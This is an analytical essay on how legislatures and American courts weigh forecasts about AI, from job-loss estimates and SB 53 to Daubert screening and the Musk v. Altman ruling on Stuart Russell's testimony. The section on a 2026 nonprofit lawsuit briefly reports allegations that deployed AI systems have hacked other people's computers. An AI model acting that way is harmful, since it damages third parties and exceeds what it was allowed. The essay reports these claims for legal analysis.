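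Outside critics go further. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. Naam compared inferred horizons with companies' internal data and calculates that by September 2026 an extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own staff's real work. METR accepts the general point that its tasks are cleaner than real work. It has also started testing judgment, for example by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

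### From susceptible jobs to lost jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Politicians and journalists have quoted the figure ever since as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs will disappear.

With help from machine learning researchers at a workshop, Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels, using government data on how much each occupation depends on skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They classified occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of workers. A different threshold would have changed that figure. They suggested that these jobs could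 be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", but said they had not tried to estimate how many would actually be automated, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance.

In 2016, three economists writing for the OECD estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They looked at what individual workers do instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. That December, a White House report gave a range of 9 to 47 percent of jobs threatened over the next decade or two. Giving the range was fairer than quoting either number alone, but it presented a disagreement about method as uncertainty about the future. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025. This growth refutes the popular version of the claim, that the jobs would disappear. It doesn't refute the original claim that they could be automated,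 because employers can go on hiring for years in an occupation that is automatable.

In October 2025 the minority staff of the Senate's health, education and labor committee, who work for Senator Bernie Sanders, published a report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs, about three in five, in a decade. The staff got the number by asking ChatGPT to estimate how far AI could replace workers in each occupation. The estimates included 89 percent for fast food and counter workers, 64 percent for accountants and 47 percent for truck drivers.

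Other researchers could find the faults in Frey and Osborne's method because they could examine its labels and model. Nobody can do that with ChatGPT's answer. A language model asked for such a percentage will produce one whether or not the number has any basis, and its training text probably included many articles about Frey and Osborne. Their paper gave accountants a 94 percent probability of being automatable, while the staff's 64 percent is a share of jobs replaced, but in a headline the two would look like rival estimates of the same thing. The staff's claim covers adoption as well as capability, so it needed evidence about what employers would pay for and how quickly, and ChatGPT had none beyond what others had written.

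The staff wrote only that the forecast outcome "could" happen. They also disclosed that they had used ChatGPT, which allowed Sanders' opponents to point out the method, as some did.

### What the laws themselves rest on

Enacted AI laws rely on forecasts much less than the debate around them does. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the law's findings, the legislature expresses concern that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but gives no date for AGI or probability of extinction. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

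The findings draw on a report by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing the stricter 2024 bill. The group argued that evidence for policy should include predictions as well as observed harms, as long as the predictions come from historical experience and technical methods such as modeling, simulations and adversarial testing. It wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This is close to the position that forecasts should count only if they pass a test, which a p(doom) given without supporting analysis would fail.

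New York's RAISE Act works in a similar way. Its duties depend on facts such as the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue, so they would make sense whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2067. California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, so legislators can correct outdated assumptions about which models are at the frontier.

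Banning a technology requires much more from a forecast. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Nobody has seen a superintelligence do harm, so the case for banning one has to rest on predictions that companies could build it and that people would lose control of it. Test results and trends bear only on the first prediction. The ban on precursors may need less forecasting, depending on how broad the traits are. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. If so, anyone can examine those systems.

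### Why courts leave these claims alone

If Congress passed such a ban and a company challenged it, the government probably wouldn't have to prove either prediction. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The Court reasoned that voters, rather than judges, should correct legislators who guess badly.

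Courts review laws that restrict speech more closely. Congress once required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, predicting that many would otherwise fail. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four, after asking whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. In 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California argued that its legislature could make a predictive judgment from competing psychological studies, but the Court did not accept that for a law restricting what people may read or play. A law that limited what a chatbot may tell its users, or required companies to publish opinions about their models' dangers, might therefore have to meet a higher standard of evidence than a ban on building the model.

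Courts also defer to agencies' forecasts, and the leading case concerned a forecast reaching thousands of years ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide how to count the environmental effects of storing nuclear waste when licensing power plants. It assumed that no radioactive material would escape once a storage site was sealed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that nobody could know this. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with the commission. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

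The commission based its forecast of zero on evidence it called tentative but favorable. It acknowledged the uncertainty and offset its optimism by assuming that much more gas would escape before the site was sealed than was likely. The Court approved that process without deciding that the forecast was right.

Less than three weeks later, the Court rejected a different agency's prediction. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it expected carmakers to install belts that people could detach and leave off. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Court found that the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags, and had not adequately justified its pessimism about the belts. So an agency can lose a forecasting case by ignoring an obvious alternative, even if its forecast might be correct.

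When courts defer to agencies' predictions, they protect low estimates of risk as well as high ones. A future AI regulator that assumed a negligible chance of losing control of AI could win in court, as the nuclear commission did, if it addressed the contrary evidence. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it did little to change how courts review agencies' factual predictions.

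### Whether hearings and opponents do the filtering

A defender of this system would say that judges aren't the only check. Bills go through hearings, amendments, votes in two chambers and a possible veto, and at each stage someone has a motive to attack a weak forecast. California is the best example. Opponents attacked the 2024 bill as a response to speculative harms, and the governor vetoed it. Experts then spent months on a report, and the law that followed has narrower duties and findings that contain no claims about dates or probabilities.

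METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the same Senate hearing where Kokotajlo gave his 50 percent forecast. Painter told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators heard a forecast from one witness and a record of incidents from another.

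But most hearings are poor places to test a forecast. The committee's majority picks most of the witnesses, and each senator usually has only a few minutes for questions. Lying to Congress is a crime, but a witness who sincerely believes a bad forecast isn't lying. Opponents have no reason to correct an error that helps them, and they often answer one unsupported forecast with another. Krishnan, for example, challenged uncertain predictions of imminent AGI but put a false claim in their place.

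Congress does screen forecasts of what bills would cost. Before most bills reach the floor, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office publishes an estimate and its reasoning, and it later compares its projections with what happened. Legislators complain about the estimates, but they can't easily substitute their own. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it cut off the office's funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does some of that work, but members can quote a date for AGI or a count of lost jobs without having anyone review it first.

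## How courts screen expert predictions

American judges screen forecasts more strictly than Congress or anyone else who uses them. A lawyer who wants an expert to tell a jury when AGI will arrive may first have to persuade a judge that the expert's method is reliable. Judges developed this reliability test mostly in disputes about the past, such as whether a drug caused an injury, and they have applied it unevenly to claims about the future.

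### From general acceptance to reliable methods

In the early 1920s James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a lie detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court agreed, because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field. Many American courts adopted this standard. It spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but a sound new method may take years to gain acceptance. The result also depends on who counts as the field. For example, counting only lie detector examiners would favor admitting lie detector tests, because examiners generally accept them.

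*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) concerned two boys born with limb defects, whose mothers had taken the drug Bendectin for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of earlier human studies. The lower courts excluded this evidence under the *Frye* standard. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts, and that judges must decide for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid and relevant to the case.

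The Court suggested considering whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control how people apply it, and whether it is generally accepted. The boys still lost, because the appeals court applied the new test in 1995 and excluded their experts again.

Four years after *Daubert*, the Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, blamed his illness on PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the equipment he worked on. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with huge doses of PCBs.

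*Joiner*'s requirement that the data adequately support an expert's conclusion is probably the hardest one for a forecast of catastrophe to meet. An expert on AI risk can cite real test results and then give a probability of extinction that nobody could calculate from them. In 2026, a judge excluded an opinion on AI risk that relied on such percentages. *Joiner* also requires appeals courts to defer to trial judges on these decisions, so two judges could rule differently on the same expert and both be upheld.

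*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen testimony to every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience. A minivan's tire had blown out, killing a passenger, and a tire analyst inspected the tire and concluded that it was defective. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. Experts must work with the same rigor in court as in their own profession, so a forecaster can't avoid screening by admitting that forecasting isn't a science. Geoffrey Hinton, who has called his estimate of the risk from AI a gut feeling, would have trouble meeting that standard.

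Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, reports that many courts had been treating Rule 702's requirements as a matter of how much weight the jury should give expert testimony (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets those requirements. A judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced must therefore exclude the testimony.

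Under the new wording, an expert could testify about an unlikely event, such as a dam failure with a 10 percent chance of happening within a decade, as long as the method used to estimate that chance is probably reliable. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of the *Frye* standard.

### Forecasts produced by AI

An economist who bases testimony on an AI system's output must show that the system is reliable. The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this. A Senate staff member might similarly try to testify to ChatGPT's forecast that AI will replace 64 percent of accountants.

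Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. The judge would apply the standards of Rule 702 when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the evidence would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union said that parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases, while other commenters wanted to see how AI develops first. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

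In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI, defined to include systems that make predictions. The party offering the evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though other proof would do in exceptional cases. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether anyone independent of its developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless validation studies show a low error rate.

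ChatGPT's estimate for accountants would almost certainly fail a court's screening, because nobody has compared a large set of such estimates with what later happened to the jobs. An AI system with a long, scored record on similar questions might pass, as an expert could under Cooke's model.

The committee did not publish the new draft for comment, and in June the judiciary's senior rules committee also declined to move ahead, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

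Bellin would instead expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Courts would then exclude what ChatGPT "told" a witness unless an existing exception applied. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin's approach would still stop the staff member from repeating the accountants' figure, and it would not require the judge to understand how ChatGPT works.

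### The fight over the judges' manual

Judges can learn about an unfamiliar science from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which also contains Diamond and colleagues' criteria for survey evidence. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she had used the manual to supplement, and sometimes replace, what the lawyers told her (*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*). The fourth edition, published in December 2025, was the first in 15 years and added chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science.

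On January 29, 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center, which publishes the manual with the National Academies, to withdraw the climate chapter. Some of them also urged Congress to investigate the center and perhaps cut its funding, according to *Authors’ Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”* by Wentz and Horton (2026), who wrote the chapter. The center's director replied on February 6 with a one-sentence letter saying the center had omitted the chapter (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026). In an open letter, 28 of the manual's co-authors called this a "political attack" that left judges without a way to evaluate literature the parties cherry-pick (*Scientists Condemn Removal of Climate Chapter From US Judges’ Reference Manual*).

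The National Academies kept the climate science chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* on their website until August. By then, President Trump had ordered officials to look at the Academies' funding, according to Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026). The National Academy of Sciences announced an independent review of how the chapter was produced, which it said was "not about the validity of climate science" (*NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, 2026). It announced on October 15 that the review had started.

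The attorneys general objected that both authors had ties to a Columbia University center on climate law and had consulted nobody who disagreed with them. For example, they said the chapter ignored a recent Department of Energy climate report. Five climate contrarians wrote that report, and scientists have criticized it extensively, so omitting it is a weak reason to withdraw the chapter.

Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of how scientists and advocates use climate research, makes a more serious charge. In *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, Pielke (2026) alleges that more than 40 percent of the text on linking extreme weather to climate change was copied or lightly reworded from a 2020 law review article. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, runs the Columbia center and also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies.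 If Pielke is right, judges should have been told about the source, even if every sentence was accurate. In *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual*, Mogensen reports that Wentz and Horton say scientists and judges reviewed their chapter as strictly as the others.

Judges hearing climate cases now have to rely more on experts paid by the parties. A chapter on forecasts of AI risk could face similar attacks, since AI companies and the people suing them would both want to influence it.

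### "Only most of the time"

Courts routinely admit some predictions, such as an economist's estimate of an injured worker's lost future wages. The economist can base the estimate on life tables and the earnings of many similar workers. It may be wrong for that worker, but the records show how such people usually fare.

Texas prosecutors have used a much weaker kind of prediction in death penalty cases. State law allowed a death sentence only if the jury found "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and remain a threat to society. In 1978 a jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him then testified that he would be dangerous. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

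In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that psychiatrists could testify about whether a defendant would be violent in the future, and Texas executed Thomas Barefoot the next year. The American Psychiatric Association had told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three. Justice Byron White wrote that nobody claimed psychiatrists were "always wrong with respect to future dangerousness, only most of the time". He expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad predictions.

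A prediction that is usually wrong can still be informative. If 10 percent of a group will be violent, and a third of the people a psychiatrist picks from it will be, the people picked are more than three times as likely to be violent as the group average. An honest witness with that record would have told Barefoot's jury that the chance was about one in three. Even that estimate would have been hard to justify, because the association's figure came from research on mentally ill people with a history of violence. Grigson claimed to be certain, and the jurors had no record of his past predictions to check his claim against.

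In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, reviewed the cases of 155 prisoners whom the prosecution's experts had called dangerous. About 5 percent later committed an assault in prison that caused more than minor injuries. The group has a stake in the issue, and prison gives people fewer opportunities for violence, but the rate is far below 100 percent.

*Barefoot* held that the Constitution didn't forbid the testimony, but a state can still exclude it under its own evidence rules. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the highest criminal court in Texas found that a trial judge should have excluded a psychiatrist's prediction. The psychiatrist had used his own method and had never checked whether his earlier predictions came true. The court still upheld the death sentence because it concluded that the mistake had not affected the result.

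Two years later, California's courts were stricter in a dispute over money. Sargon, a small dental implant company, sued the University of Southern California over a botched clinical trial. Sargon's highest annual profit had been about $100,000. Its expert planned to testify that the company would have become a world leader and had lost between $200 million and more than $1 billion, depending on how innovative the jury thought it was. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony as speculation. The expert had compared Sargon with the industry's largest companies, which it didn't resemble, so the forecast, like many about AI, had no suitable reference class.

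### Asking scientists about the lie detector

Supporters and opponents of the polygraph, the modern lie detector, both surveyed members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, who study how mental states affect the body. The surveys left judges unconvinced about the polygraph.

| Survey | What members judged | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1982 | Whether the polygraph is a useful diagnostic tool alongside other information | About 60% |
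| Amato and Honts, 1993 | The same question | About 60% |
| Iacono and Lykken, 1997 | Whether the most common type of polygraph test rests on sound psychological principles | 36% |

The answers are compatible. A scientist might think that a test lacks a sound theory but is useful because nervous suspects confess when they take it. A judge who wanted to know whether scientists believe the test detects lies would learn little from the first question. The response rates also differed, at about 30 percent in 1993 and about 90 percent in 1997.

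Charles Honts defended the polygraph, and William Iacono and David Lykken were among its best-known critics, so each side's survey supported its own view. Supporters also argued that only members who knew the research well should count, since those members had rated the test more highly. This argument is reasonable, but people who think a technique is worthless may be less likely to study it closely. The same self-selection may distort AI surveys.

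In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, writing that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". Conflicting surveys therefore worked against the side that needed to prove agreement. A lawyer who cited ESPAI's median to show that researchers generally accept a 5 percent extinction risk would have the same problem, because respondents' estimates varied so widely.

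### Whether judges can apply the test

In *Daubert*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected to making judges ask whether a theory is falsifiable, meaning whether some observation could prove it wrong. He wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by falsifiability and suspected that some other judges would be too.

*Asking the Gatekeepers*, a survey of 400 state trial judges published by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues in 2001, found that most judges supported their role in screening evidence and considered falsifiability and error rates useful guidelines. These are the factors that matter most for a forecast, but only about one in twenty judges gave an answer that showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and the share for error rates was similar. Judges may do better in court, where they have written arguments and expert witnesses to explain the issues.

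In an experiment, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that one side wanted to use in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no difference to whether judges would admit the study, although judges with some scientific training rated the sound study more highly. The judges had only a short description and no opposing expert, so they may screen evidence better in court than they did in the experiment.

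In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed forensic evidence, including bite mark and hair comparisons. Its report, quoted by Gallagher Law Library (2009), described judges and lawyers "who often lack the scientific expertise necessary" to understand such evidence. Courts had admitted some of these techniques for decades and continued to do so after *Daubert*.

Other researchers have looked for *Daubert*'s effects in court records. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of RAND studied 399 federal opinions from 1980 to 1999. The share of challenged evidence that judges found unreliable rose after the decision, then fell after 1997. Lawyers may have started choosing better experts, or dropped weak ones before anyone could challenge them. If defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter, they would move more cases to federal court when their state still used *Frye*. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested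 this in 2005 and found no clear difference. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito examined a much larger set of cases in 2013 and concluded that *Daubert* was stricter.

None of this shows whether judges now make better decisions. Researchers can count how often judges exclude experts, but they usually can't tell whether a judge was right to do so, because in most lawsuits nobody finds out whether the expert was right. Predictions are a partial exception, because researchers could collect expert forecasts from old cases, including excluded ones, and check which came true, much as the Texas Defender Service did with forecasts of violence.

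### A climate scenario that became a legal duty

The Dutch courts took a different route in a case brought by Urgenda, an environmental foundation. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

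The 25 percent figure came from a table in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment. The table showed that developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 to keep greenhouse gases at about 450 parts per million. It didn't predict what any country would do. To turn the range into a duty, the courts had to accept the goal, apply the group's range to one country, and choose the lowest figure.

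Dutch civil courts have no jury and no equivalent of *Daubert* screening, and judges generally treat undisputed facts as established. The government accepted the panel's findings on the danger of climate change. It had also endorsed the 25 to 40 percent range at international meetings, and its own target had been 30 percent until 2011. The Supreme Court found that the government had not properly explained why a smaller cut would be responsible. The government's endorsement of the range mattered as much as the science behind it. Someone asking a court to impose Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million on AI companies could not point to a similar endorsement, because no government has adopted that limit.

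A Dutch appeals court has refused to set one company's emissions target from a global scenario. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45 percent by 2030, based on what the world as a whole would need to do. The appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on what percentage a single company should have to cut.

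## AI forecasts in court

In *Musk v. Altman*, a federal judge in California had to decide whether an expert could tell a jury the odds that AI will wipe out humanity. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and provided most of its early money. In 2024 he sued Sam Altman and the company, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's mission by building a for-profit business. He claimed as much as $134 billion. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell to explain the dangers of AI, which Musk said were his reason for making OpenAI a charity.

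### Four opinions, one excluded

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Stuart Russell's testimony, calling him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. On March 25, 2026, she admitted three of his four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's specific objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | None beyond relevance and prejudice | Admitted |
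| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | None beyond relevance and prejudice | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Rests on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

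OpenAI argued that Russell's opinions were irrelevant because he had not assessed its safety practices. The judge disagreed because the opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She found his long experience and his evidence of massive private investment sufficient to support his opinion on incentives.

Russell's opinion on catastrophe failed because of the extinction probabilities he cited to support it. OpenAI objected that they rested "entirely on unsourced hearsay that he hasn't analyzed himself", and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge ruled that an expert can't be a "conduit" for what other people said outside court. If Russell had repeated Dario Amodei's figure, OpenAI's lawyers could not have asked Amodei how he arrived at it.

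She also relied on Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families, Local News Matters reported.

At the same hearing, the lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which seems to contradict the order. The lawyer's range may be Amodei's 10 to 25 percent restated as a yearly rate, since 1 to 3 percent a year compounds to about 10 to 26 percent over ten years.

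According to PC Gamer, Russell said in his deposition that the numbers from Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and others were "all in this range", then compared them with his own limit of 1 in 100 million per year. He had probably converted their estimates to yearly rates for that comparison, and the lawyer treated the result as Russell's own. Converting a guess to a yearly rate doesn't make it better supported, and it adds an assumption about the time period, because company leaders usually give their figures without a deadline.

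### The trial

The order left some doubt about how much the judge had excluded, because she objected to the opinion "to the extent it relies on" the probabilities. That might have let Russell call the risks catastrophic without giving a number. On April 30, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steve Molo argued that many experts thought AI could kill everyone. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred testimony on extinction or catastrophe, with or without numbers. She said Russell could discuss "the risks I've found credible". She also pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field, and told Molo that this trial was not about AI's safety risks, though such a trial might happen "one day in a federal court in this country".

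Russell testified on May 4, at $5,000 an hour. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he described discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also predicted that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else. Nobody has built AGI, and he could not have given an error rate for this forecast. The judge objected to probabilities borrowed from others and to talk of catastrophe, so Russell could still say much about the future.

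Musk told the jurors that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026), and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. He was testifying about events he had taken part in, so he didn't have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony, and his fears helped explain why he had founded OpenAI. The jury therefore heard the most alarming forecasts from a man with billions of dollars at stake, while the professor had to avoid the subject of extinction.

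On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Bennett and Holmes of PBS report that the judge then dismissed the case. Because the jury decided on the deadline, the verdict doesn't show whether Russell's testimony persuaded anyone. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) argues that the testimony stopped short of the central legal question anyway. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeals court would have little reason to reconsider the ruling on Russell, since nothing Russell could have said about extinction would change when Musk sued.

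### What the ruling left open

The judge excluded extinction probabilities cited by one expert, Russell, who had declined to adopt them. A lawyer who cites the order as a holding that courts must exclude all such probabilities would overstate it. The judge never considered whether anyone could test them or estimate their error rate, and other judges don't have to follow her ruling. When she admitted Russell's other opinions, she found only that a jury could hear them, not that AI is dangerous.

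She also allowed lawyers to ask her to revisit the exclusion during the trial. They could do so if the other side raised an excluded subject, or if they wanted to use excluded evidence to challenge a witness's credibility. For example, if Altman had told jurors that extinction by AI was science fiction, Musk's lawyers could have asked to confront him with a 2023 statement, signed by both Altman and Russell, that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

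The judge took the "conduit" language from a criminal case, *United States v. Shih*. In criminal cases, the rule partly protects the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses, which OpenAI did not have in a civil case. But Rule 703 would probably have led to the same result. It lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would, but limits what they can repeat to the jury. Russell had testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from, so he would have struggled to show that relying on them was reasonable.

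In the same order, the judge admitted a rough number that nobody could check. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk. OpenAI objected that Wazzan used no accepted method and picked convenient factors. The judge replied that experts in uncertain fields often develop new approaches, and that the choice of factors affected how much weight his testimony deserved, not whether the jury could hear it. Rule 702 was amended in 2023 partly because judges readily treated such objections as a matter of weight.

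Wazzan was in a stronger position than Russell, who borrowed his figures, because he made his own estimate and explained how he reached it from Musk's financial contributions, the ownership shares the founders discussed in 2017, Musk's stake in his own AI company and his non-financial help. An expert who calculated an extinction probability and explained the steps could argue for the same treatment. OpenAI would answer that the data don't support the conclusion, which is the reason the experts' testimony was excluded in *Joiner*. It could also still argue prejudice, and that argument is much stronger against testimony about human extinction than against testimony about a share of a company's value.

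A survey presented by its own author would have avoided part of Russell's problem. The judge excluded testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal article, because none of the witnesses had written it. But she allowed two former OpenAI directors to testify about an article they had written for The Economist. Katja Grace could likewise have answered questions about how her team chose respondents and worded the survey.

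The researchers' answers would still be statements made outside court. Rule 803(3) makes an exception for statements about a person's current state of mind, but generally not when a party uses a person's belief to prove that it is true. Grace could probably have told a jury that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, as evidence of what researchers think, but she could not have used the survey to prove that the chance is 5 percent.

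Even the narrower use would probably have failed in Musk's case, because researchers' opinions in 2023 had little bearing on what OpenAI promised in 2015. The survey would be far more useful in a lawsuit over whether a company ignored a danger that people in its field took seriously.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed a case much closer to the trial Gonzalez Rogers had imagined, though in state court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models.

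Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law. One is deploying systems that hack other people's computers, which the plaintiffs say has already happened. Another is developing AGI or superintelligence. To rule that this development is unlawful because it is dangerous, a judge would have to accept a forecast of what such systems would do.

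The plaintiffs rely on the companies' leaders for much of that forecast, and some of the quotations are incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint says that Altman "announced" in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The Decoder's version of the quotation has "sort of" before "lead". Omitting those words and using "announced" both make an offhand remark sound like a considered prediction. The complaint does include the rest of his sentence, about the great companies that people would create in the meantime. The complaint's source is a 2024 article from a Stanford institute, so someone other than the lawyers may have shortened the quotation. The lawyers could have avoided the problem by checking a recording.

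The complaint reports more accurately that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. He didn't say that everyone would die, and the future could also go very badly through war or dictatorship. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) also reports that he gave a 3 in 4 chance of it going well. Two months earlier, Axios had listed his 25 percent alongside estimates of human extinction.

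Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", though he allowed that people might think the probability small. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) describes the suit as citing Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on AI's potential to destroy civilization. This description fits Musk's words better than Amodei's, and readers could easily conclude that Amodei sees a one in four chance of the end of civilization.

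### Why a company's own words are different

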